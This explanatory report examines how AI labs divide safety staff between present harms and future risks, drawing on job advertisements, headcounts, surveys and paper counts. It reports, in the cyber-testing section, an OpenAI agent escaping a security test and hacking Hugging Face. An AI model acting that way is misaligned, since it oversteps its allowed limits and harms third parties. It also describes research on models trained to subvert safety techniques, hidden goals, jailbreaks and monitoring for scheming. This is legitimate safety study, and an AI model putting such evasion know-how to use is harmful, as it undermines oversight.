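# How AI labs divide safety staff between present harms and future risks

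## Which safety work deals with present harms and which with future risks?

AI companies employ safety staff, whose main job is to reduce the harm that AI does or could do. Some deal with harm that the companies' products cause now, such as fraud or distress among users. Others prepare for dangers from more capable systems, such as help with biological weapons or AI that people can no longer control. No company appears to publish how its safety staff are divided between the two, so outsiders must infer this from job advertisements, papers, headcounts and accounts from former staff.

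Two jobs at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate the two kinds of safety work. The *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being* would write usage policies on delusions, emotional attachment and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), and would review flagged content. The advertisement asks for knowledge of mental health, preferably with an advanced degree in clinical psychology, psychiatry or social work. The *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* would work on "risks from powerful future systems". One sample project is to train language models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques and test how well they succeed. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a similar project, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and then asked teams who did not know the goal to investigate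 the model.

Anthropic offered $190,000 to $245,000 for the policy job and $350,000 to $500,000 for the research job. The division of safety staff could therefore look quite different by headcount than by total salary.

Present harms are damage that AI products already do, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes, discrimination, loss of privacy, and harm to distressed users. OpenAI estimated that in any given week 0.15% of users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, express suicidal intent and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is over a million people.

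Future risks are large-scale dangers that people expect from more capable systems, and two of them dominate the labs' work. Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, found that some definitions of loss of control include failures of current systems while others cover only very advanced AI. Its own scale runs from "deviation" (minor and easy to stop) through "bounded" (severe, but people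 can still interrupt it) to "strict" (severe and hard to undo), and only the strict end fully matches the definition given here.

### The usual teams, and a rule for sorting them

A job, team or paper counts as *present* if the lab describes its purpose as reducing harm that products already cause, and as *future* if the lab describes its purpose as reducing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It counts as *both* if the lab's description includes both kinds of harm, or if it includes neither but the work clearly addresses both.

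The age of the model studied does not affect whether safety work is classed as dealing with present harms or future risks. Nearly all safety experiments use existing models, so research on today's Claude can still count as work on future risks. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens also counts as work on future risks, although it is already in use, because the mass harm it guards against has not happened.

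| Usual name | The work | Usual code |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, or trust and safety | Filters, monitoring and enforcement that limit misuse of a released product | Both, leaning present |
| Product policy | Written rules on what users may do with a product | Present, except rules on weapons |
| Responsible AI | Fairness, privacy, transparency and social effects | Present |
| Red teaming | Attacks on the company's own model by testers who play ill-intentioned users | Depends on the harm they test for |
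| Preparedness | OpenAI's name for testing whether its models have catastrophic capabilities, and for planning how to contain them | Future |
| Interpretability | Study of a model's internal computations, to learn how it gets from input to output | Future if the stated worry is deception, otherwise both |
| Alignment | Research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend | Future, except work on current products |

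Some names cover both kinds of work. Anthropic's *Product Policy Manager, User Well-being* works in Safeguards, a department Anthropic has also called "Trust & Safety". Anthropic says the head of one policy group there is responsible for radicalisation, child safety, user well-being, manipulation and election integrity. An analyst in the same department helps build features that would connect users to crisis services. But Anthropic also lists "Safeguards Research" among the topics for its alignment researchers, so a count based on the word "safeguards" would wrongly class some of them as working on present harms.

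Work coded "both" is not necessarily split evenly between present harms and future risks. Dividing it accurately would require figures for staff time in full-time equivalents (one FTE is one person's full working time), which the labs do not release. The best available answer is therefore a range. If a lab has 10 people on present harms, 20 on future risks and 20 on both, the share of effort that goes to present harms is between 20% (10 of 50) and 60% (30 of 50).

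### Hard cases

Training a model on human feedback may be the hardest activity to place, because it deals with both present harms and future risks. People compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind they prefer. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that the method is useful because people find it easier to judge a good answer than to write one. The training makes a chatbot less likely to insult or mislead today's customers. It is also a standard tool of alignment research. Anthropic gives its alignment team the job of training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and counts familiarity with feedback methods in favour of applicants for this kind of work.

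The method works less well once a model knows more than the people who judge it. Researchers on *scalable oversight* are trying to solve this problem. In one approach, called debate, a model defends its answer against a challenger, often a copy of itself, and a person judges which argued better. This research counts as work on future risks, although it grew out of the same method.

Jailbreak defence deals with both present harms and future risks, unless a lab states that a particular defence covers only, say, biological weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, and the same technique may produce hate speech or bomb-making instructions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini trace both outputs to the text on which the developer trained the model. Engineers at Anthropic monitor models, prevent misuse and look after user well-being in a single job.

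A cyber test counts as work on future risks when the lab describes it as a check for catastrophic capability, as work on present harms when the lab is concerned with everyday abuse, and as both when the lab does not specify. The purpose matters because the same test of how well a model hacks can help a lab assess the risk of ordinary crime, of major attacks, and of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaking out of its confinement. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for continuous study of models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, since such models might power agents that mount attacks without human help. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and hacked the startup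 Hugging Face, as Cameron reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026).

Monitoring AI agents is one of the clearest examples of work that addresses both present harms and future risks. In its advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, OpenAI describes one team that studies how people could supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems and also builds the monitors for its current coding agents. The failures on the team's list include overeagerness and poor instruction-following, which annoy customers today, as well as covert actions and a tendency to scheme.

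Testing models before release can address present harms as well as future risks. For example, OpenAI has added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

### Why "speculative" is a disputed word

Critics who think future risks get too much attention often call them speculative. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) includes some examples. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The scholar Kate Crawford called such concerns "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

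"Speculative" can mean that the evidence is thin or that the event is unlikely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only in the first sense. The paper assesses 19 empirical studies on eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help). Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed badly on any of these was graded "speculative". Autonomous replication as a whole got the same grade because the only two studies of it point in opposite directions.

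Uuk and colleagues grade loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, and they stress that this is not an estimate of probability. No study met their standard for a stronger finding that a dangerous property is present. Half of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, and the studies they chose probably lean toward striking results, so the modest grade is somewhat more credible. However, it covers models released up to mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. Uuk and colleagues also point out that nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. Evidence for those properties would therefore stay thin however large the danger was.

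*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* took a similar position in August 2026. It says there is growing evidence that AI systems can undermine human control, but that their present capabilities are not enough for a loss of control.

The strength of the evidence also doesn't divide neatly between present harms and future risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on cyber risks as robust, while evidence on risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It also says that incidents of scams and non-consensual sexual images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

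### Whether to draw the line at all

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should drop the distinction between present harms and future risks. They observe that many researchers treat AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe from future systems, which marginalizes bias, misinformation and privacy. They would define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

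They argue that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that nothing about interpretability or robustness testing ties it to catastrophe in particular. Several catastrophic risks are also larger versions of harms that researchers on social effects already study, such as damage to democratic processes. They also object on practical grounds to a field limited to catastrophe. Such a field automatically excludes other useful work and leaves experts on present harms out of policy discussions. Of two papers with similar experiments, it accepts as safety research only the one whose writers claim relevance to future systems. It also lets developers talk about safety while they resist regulation. They conclude that AI labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

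The practical part of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is weaker than it looks. They compare a field that works only on catastrophe with one that, by stipulation, backs whatever reduces harm most, so the second wins nearly by definition. A real company with one merged team might neglect rare disasters because present complaints get more attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do answer the related worry that catastrophe would lose priority under their definition. They say it would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it would not. Their remark about framing is harder to answer, and it applies to the sorting rule above, because a lab's own description shows how the lab presents its work, which may differ from the harm the work prevents.

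*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) distinguishes safety in general from existential safety, the prevention of human extinction, rather than present harms from future risks, and traces how work on one can contribute to the other. Critch and Krueger thought no AI system in use in 2020 was capable enough to pose an existential risk. A solution to a present safety problem, for instance in self-driving cars, helps with existential safety if it still works on far more powerful systems. If it stops working there, it may do damage by giving people false confidence. They usually place fairness and accountability outside safety, but these could become questions of survival once AI has enough influence over the world, just as badly governed institutions can endanger the public now. Researchers often don't know, when they develop a technique,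 whether it will carry over to stronger systems, which is another reason to expect a large group of "both".

Prunkl and Whittlestone criticize the terms "near-term" and "long-term" and would replace them with four dimensions, each a matter of degree: capabilities (how advanced the AI is), impacts (how far off its effects are), certainty (how well people understand the issue) and extremity (how large the harm is). They object partly because the old terms lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon.

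"Near-term" and "long-term" merge three separate scales, which are time (covering both capabilities and impacts), severity and certainty. Real cases often fall at different points on each. A biological attack aided by a model already on sale would be close in time and extreme in severity, but its likelihood is uncertain. Discrimination by current software is already happening and well documented, but Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether it could make inequality irreversible.

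The codes "present" and "future" have a similar problem. Job losses from automation could be very large, but they are neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, found no effect on total employment and only some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Staff who study these effects are coded as present, under responsible AI, even if most of the losses are still to come.

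## How many people do the labs employ on safety, and on which kind?

Outside estimates of safety staff at the leading labs range from fewer than 100 to nearly 400. Much of the gap comes from differences in which jobs people count as safety work. None of the estimates separates staff who work on present harms from those who work on future risks.

The largest figure comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Roughly 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

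Olson called this a rough estimate, and according to Mentat she neither disclosed her method nor defined a safety role. The 373 may or may not include people who investigate fraud or write policy on distressed users. Olson cites AI's effects on mental health as one reason for alarm, so she had present harms in mind too, but she may not have counted the staff who deal with those effects.

There is better evidence for the OpenAI figure. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company and also put its safety staff at about 200. Techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists the groups that Kolter described:

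- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness
- alignment
- model policy, which develops the Model Spec (OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave)
- other teams that carry out investigations

If the 200 covers all of these groups, it mixes both kinds of safety work, from preparedness to investigations. Investigations resemble the enforcement side of safeguards, so they probably focus more on present harms. Techyes gives no size for any group, so most of the 200 could be working on either kind.

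### What moves the 3.4%

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a critical commentary on Olson's column. On that figure, safety staff made up 4.4% of OpenAI (200 of 4,500). The other three companies together had about 173 safety staff among some 6,500 employees, or 2.7%. OpenAI accounted for 41% of the employees in Olson's count but 54% of the safety staff, so any error in its safety headcount has a large effect on the total. The combined share would fall to 2.5% if OpenAI had 100 safety staff and rise to 4.3% if it had 300.

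The combined share also hides large differences between the companies. Mentat points out that it overstates the share at xAI, whose two or three safety staff would be at most 0.3% of a company of 1,000 people. Anthropic's share is harder to work out because Mentat gives no separate figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which together have about 170 of the total after subtracting OpenAI and xAI. Intelligibberish puts Anthropic's workforce at about 1,500. If 100 of the 170 worked at Anthropic, its share would be 6.7%, well above OpenAI's, but if only 50 did, it would be 3.3%, below OpenAI's.

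Even Anthropic's total headcount is uncertain. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts it at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. That figure and the 1,500 from March can both be right only if the company more than tripled in under three months. A safety staff of 100 would be 2% of 5,000 employees.

A wider definition of safety would raise the share, but perhaps not by much. In a company of 11,000 employees, every 100 more people counted as safety staff adds 0.9 percentage points. If Olson left out 300 people who work on usage policy, enforcement and security, adding them would bring the share to 6.1%. The share would reach 10% only if she had missed more than 700 people.

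Security staff are the most debatable addition. Many of them protect passwords and customer data, as they would at any company. Others try to stop thieves or foreign governments from stealing AI models, which is a safety job if the thief could use a stolen model to cause mass harm. Companies may well count security staff as safety staff. When the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about their technical safety teams for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta included an AI security team.

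The share can also fall while the number of safety staff grows. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with the new hires going to product development, engineering, research and sales. If OpenAI still had 200 safety staff at that size, their share would be 2.5%. Keeping it at 4.4% would require about 155 of the 3,500 new employees to work on safety.

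### A narrower count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives much lower figures for the labs. It estimates that about 600 FTEs worldwide, including those at universities, charities and government institutes, work on technical AI safety, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together account for 90 of the technical FTEs, about 15%. If Olson's 373 people were all technical researchers of this kind, four companies would employ more than 60% of the worldwide total.

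| Company | Technical safety FTEs in 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | Governance FTEs in 2025 (same source) | Full-time safety staff in March 2026 (Olson's count, from Mentat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | About 200 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Not listed | About 170 together with Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | About 170 together with Anthropic |
| Meta | 5 | Not listed | Not counted |
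| xAI | Not listed | Not listed | 2 or 3 |

The post's author checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and published work and the people associated with it, then made "an intuitive guess". For the big labs, the author relied partly on research agendas and papers, and included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. This method will miss people whose work never appears in a paper. Publications are also a doubtful guide to a lab's priorities, a limitation that *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* acknowledges in its own measurements.

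Several commenters thought the lab figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, and another was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few. The author agreed that the figures might be underestimates, because both companies had grown quickly, and added that many employees may work on safety only some of the time. Their work could add up to many full-time equivalents, even if none of them are listed on a safety team's page. Olson's count, which covers people who work on safety full-time, presumably leaves them out too.

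A third commenter noticed that the author's estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 edition. The estimate for 2016 had gone from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. The commenter reasoned that the author kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, so the current total was probably too low by 50% to 100%. The author replied that the new edition covers more organisations, which supports the commenter's point, but that the model had also changed. The 2022 edition assumed that an organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily. The new one assumes that each organisation has been its present size since its founding, so it counts 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. Part of the upward revision therefore comes from the change in the model and is not evidence of how many people the author is missing now.

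Even a correction of that size would leave most of the gap at OpenAI. Doubling its 15 technical FTEs and adding its 10 governance FTEs gives 40, a fifth of what Olson and Kolter reported. Growth between 2025 and 2026 doesn't explain the gap either. The post estimates that technical safety staff increase by 21% a year, which would turn 15 into 18.

The figure of 15 is also probably too low, even by a strict definition of technical safety researcher. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), OpenAI listed seven subteams and projects in technical safety research, including mechanistic interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and work against scheming. Fifteen people would be about two for each, although some may work on several.

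The definition of safety also affects which lab appears to employ the most people on it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* ranks Anthropic first among the labs and OpenAI third. Olson's count puts OpenAI first, with 200 people compared with a combined 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rankings may differ because OpenAI has many people in safeguards, policy and investigations, whom a count of researchers leaves out. Statements about a lab's "safety team" can be hard to compare for the same reason. For example, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left, but that group was much smaller than Kolter's 200.

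Subtracting OpenAI's 15 technical safety researchers from its 200 safety staff does not give the number of people who work on present harms. The remaining 185 would include people who work on future risks, such as engineers who build filters against questions about biological weapons and anyone in preparedness whom the author missed. The 15 may also include some people who work on present harms, since the post counts research on jailbreaks as technical safety. The post's categories don't help either, because it gives each organisation only one. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs appear under "interpretability", although Anthropic also has teams for alignment and safeguards.

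The post is more useful for estimating the field's growth, though with some caution. One commenter compared the 21% annual growth in technical safety staff with growth of 30% to 40% among researchers who make AI more capable. At those rates, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall by 7% to 14% a year. However, the safety field has probably grown faster than 21% a year, because the model overestimates staff numbers in the early years. The author agreed with another commenter that the estimate of about 50 FTEs for 2015 was too high.

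### Job advertisements

Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), they report that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Much of the increase came from openings for technical staff who help business customers use AI.

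The study has no separate category for safety. An alignment researcher presumably falls under research, but a policy manager for user well-being probably does not, and an engineer who builds misuse filters could be under engineering. The research share therefore sets a rough upper limit on the number of new safety researchers, but not on safety hiring as a whole. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 openings for chip development at OpenAI, which they give as 3% of its listed roles. That implies about 700 openings, so the 7% in research would be around 50 jobs, only some of them in safety research.

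Job openings are also a poor measure of existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson note that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. A company might also advertise a safety job to replace someone who resigned. The figures suggest that safety staff will become a smaller share of both companies' staff unless safety hiring keeps up with sales hiring, since sales was the largest category of openings at each.

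A researcher could sort the same advertisements by the harm each job is meant to reduce. The duties are often specific enough to do this, as in Anthropic's advertisements for jobs in user well-being policy and alignment science. No one appears to have published such a count. It would measure only planned hiring, but it would show whether new safety jobs lean toward present harms or future risks.

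### A survey that asked for the split

The Future of Life Institute has asked the companies for almost exactly the missing numbers. Its survey asks each company to list its technical safety teams, with the approximate number of full-time-equivalent staff in each, and to say whether each team works on immediate product safety or on forward-looking research. Companies are supposed to count each person once, under their main team. The survey's examples of product safety include jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests or answers). Its examples of forward-looking research are interpretability and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour.

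In the July 2026 edition of the survey, OpenAI named eight subteams and projects but gave no staff numbers. Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, its frontier red team, safeguards "and more", also without numbers. Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind returned the survey but seems to have left this question blank. xAI, which had taken part in the December 2025 edition, did not return the survey.

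Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to give a number. It reported more than 10 technical FTEs in a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, and listed no team for forward-looking research. For the December 2025 edition, Z.ai had told the Future of Life Institute that it had 20 to 30 FTEs across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams (post-training adjusts a model's behaviour after the main training), but declined to say what the teams worked on. The lower number in July may mean that Z.ai cut staff, or equally that it counted one team where it had earlier counted three.

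OpenAI's list is mostly about future risks. It includes preparedness, oversight and control, and work against scheming, but nothing specifically about fraud, discrimination or distressed users. However, the list is weak evidence of how OpenAI divides its staff, because the survey was about technical research and gave scalable oversight and dangerous capability evaluations as examples. An accurate answer would leave out most of the people who write usage policies or review reports of abuse.

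Complete answers would undercount staff on present harms, because the survey leaves out non-technical staff. They would also count some work on future risks as work on present harms, because the survey's two categories describe when the work is useful rather than which harm it prevents. For example, filters that block help with biological weapons would come under immediate product safety. To measure the division properly, the survey would need to include non-technical staff and ask which harms each team works on. The Future of Life Institute would also need the largest companies to fill in the numbers, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did in either edition.

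## What do the labs' publications show about the division?

Researchers who want to know what AI companies work on often count their papers. Papers are public and dated, and they list their authors and usually the authors' employers. The title or abstract often shows whether a paper is about hate speech or deceptive AI. The counts suggest that the labs publish much more on how to train and test models than on what happens to the people who use them. The counts are weaker evidence of how the labs divide their staff, because some safety jobs produce papers and others almost never do.

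Suppose a lab employs 50 researchers who each publish one paper a year on future risks, and 50 policy and enforcement staff who together publish one a year on present harms. Half the staff work on present harms, but 98% of the papers (50 of 51) are about future risks.

### What stays unpublished

Much of the work on present harms goes into products rather than papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found only four papers on moderation and filtering in a large collection from companies and universities, although companies use both widely. They also left out system cards, the documents released with new models in which labs often report their tests for dangerous capabilities, so some work on future risks is missing too. A count of papers could therefore miss much of OpenAI's work on both preparedness and safeguards.

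Companies also decide what their staff may publish. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give several reasons why companies might withhold safety research. Publishing it may help competitors build better models or show attackers how to get past a defence, and sharing it with foreign governments may affect national security. Sometimes staff don't want to write a paper. Delaney and colleagues expect research on resisting attacks to stay private more often than interpretability research, which is relatively unproblematic to publish. Strauss and colleagues add that a company exposes itself to lawsuits when it documents bias or manipulation in its own product, a motive for withholding research that applies mainly to present harms.

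Companies have also been publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of papers on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons. The share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking in 2018–2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026).

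Papers also differ greatly in size. One might take two people a month, and another might take 40 people a year. Strauss and colleagues divide each paper among its authors' employers, so a lab that employs two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half a paper. This prevents double counting, but a paper by 40 people at one lab still counts the same as a paper by one person. Labs also disagree on what a paper is. In an online discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and colleagues said they included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website called it a paper. They accepted that Google DeepMind might have a stricter standard.

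### Present harms in company papers

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model then sorted these by title and abstract into eight categories, such as alignment, ethics and bias, or the risks of products already on the market. The companies' papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation.

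Strauss and colleagues separately used keywords to search for papers on areas where they thought AI products carried high risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and effects on users' behaviour. Only 67 corporate papers (4% of the corporate total) covered any of these areas, compared with 217 academic papers (6%). Eight corporate papers and 53 academic ones covered misinformation. Only six corporate papers addressed behavioural topics, and none addressed addiction or the relationships users form with chatbots. By then, lawsuits had accused Character.AI of designing addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

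The 4% is a share of all 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI, including those on making models more capable, not just of the roughly 255 safety papers. (These figures all adjust for joint authorship.) Not all of the 67 papers are about safety, because a search for "financial" also finds papers on how banks could use AI. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers counted as safety research.

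Applying each area's safety percentage to the corporate papers suggests that about 32 of the 255, or one in eight, are safety papers. This estimate is rough because the percentages appear to combine companies and universities, and it leaves out most research on bias and privacy, which the keyword search did not target. Still, it is a better guide than the 4% to how the companies divide their safety research.

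The result also depends heavily on one company. Google and DeepMind, which Strauss and colleagues combine, account for 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers, or 63%. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for only 126, or 8%, so either lab could have a very different balance without much effect on the overall figure.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that corporate attention to bias has waned, and they write in their summary that only academic researchers now study it. Their detailed results support a weaker claim, that research on ethics and bias makes up a much larger share of the universities' citations than of the companies'. They also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release, rather than as a measurable difference in how a product treats groups of people. Some of the apparent decline could be a change in how papers are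 labeled, because each paper could have only one category and a paper on training a model to be less biased might be counted under alignment.

Strauss and colleagues mainly distinguish research on models before release from research on products in use, which is not the same as dividing present harms from future risks. Training on human feedback, for example, happens before release but also deals with present harms. They had two language models examine the testing papers, and the models classified 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with products in use. The proportion was about the same for companies and universities, which makes the companies look less unusual than the headline findings suggest.

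### Which future risks the labs wrote about

Delaney and colleagues studied a narrower subject, "safe AI development", which they define as developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They found 80 papers on this subject from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew the papers from the companies' websites and a keyword search of preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and put each one in the best-fitting of 11 categories.

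Four categories contained 69 of the 80 papers:

- better use of human feedback in training (31)
- interpretability (19)
- robustness, which means that a model keeps working properly on unusual or hostile inputs (10)
- safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities (9)

Three papers were about power-seeking and three were about honesty in AI systems. Two covered building AI that is safe by design, and two covered "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Only one was about "model organisms", which are models deliberately made to misbehave. None were mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or about "control", meaning methods meant to keep a model from doing damage even if it has goals its developer did not intend.

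These figures don't measure what share of the labs' safety research deals with present harms, because Delaney and colleagues excluded most of that research. They left out tests for stereotypes and hate speech, as well as work on reducing risks from systems already in use. They counted work on unlearning only if it removed dangerous knowledge, not personal data. However, the 31 papers on human feedback, or 39% of the sample, may also help with present harms.

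The map is also out of date. Anthropic has since published its experiment on a model with a hidden goal, a clear case of a model organism, and OpenAI included oversight and control in its 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute. One commenter found that, even for the period it covers, the map missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research. Delaney and colleagues replied that most of the missing papers were not on the company's website and did not have the right keywords in their titles. They did not add them, because doing so for one company would have made the comparison inconsistent. The figure of 19 interpretability papers is therefore too low, and comparisons between the three labs are unreliable.

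### Whether safety's share is rising

In January 2026 Lennart Finke published *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which tracks the share of safety research over time. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from an index that begins in 2023. A language model estimated from the titles alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's results.

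The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke found the fall most surprising and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from 2023, and that people judging by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

Finke had serious doubts about what these trends mean. Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams post more often. Every item also counts equally in the data, although a post on a company's front page is quite different from an entry in an index of papers, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap. OpenAI published only 59 posts in ten years, or about six a year, so in a typical year one post could move the safety share by 17 percentage points.

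Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found further problems. One pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website, which Finke's program apparently did not search. If Anthropic moved more of its posts there over time, its safety share would seem to fall even if its research stayed the same. Finke had expected successful capabilities research to appear after about six months, but another commenter disagreed, saying that the labs rarely publish research that improves their best language models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on science, which makes its safety share look smaller.

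Finke called the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute a much better version of the same exercise. In July 2026, Anthropic received the index's highest overall grade and ranked first in five of six areas. But the grades also reflect governance and transparency, so Anthropic could lead the index while safety makes up a shrinking share of its publications.

Even without errors, Finke's count would not show how safety research divides, because its "safety" class could include both a post on child protection and one on scheming models. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) is more relevant to this question. It examined the vocabulary of 424 articles that OpenAI had put on its website by July 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, OpenAI's articles contained 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" and seven of "ethics".

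OpenAI also uses "safety" for present harms, as in its commitment to "child safety", so the rarity of "ethics" does not show that it neglects them. The study does show that the company's own tags are a poor basis for counting. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. It also changed the tag on one 2023 article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety", so a count based on tags could change even if the research did not.

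### The same split in the wider field

The division between present harms and future risks also appears in research outside the labs. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for keywords such as "reward hacking" (safety) and "algorithmic bias" (ethics). They used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and the rest both.

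Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers together, counting only researchers with at least two papers in the sample. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. They also argue that contact between the camps depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of researchers carried 58% of the shortest links between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 53% when they assigned the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general structure of the network.

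The study has no breakdown by company and leaves out preprints, so it cannot show whether lab staff are more divided than academics. It also lacks the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) includes those papers in a newer analysis of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. In 2025 safety overtook ethics for the first time, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

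The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, as the conferences grew, but their share at the conferences on machine learning and language processing fell to 4.2%. Silva and Oduro define safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, who include robustness and explainability, so the totals in the two studies are not directly comparable.

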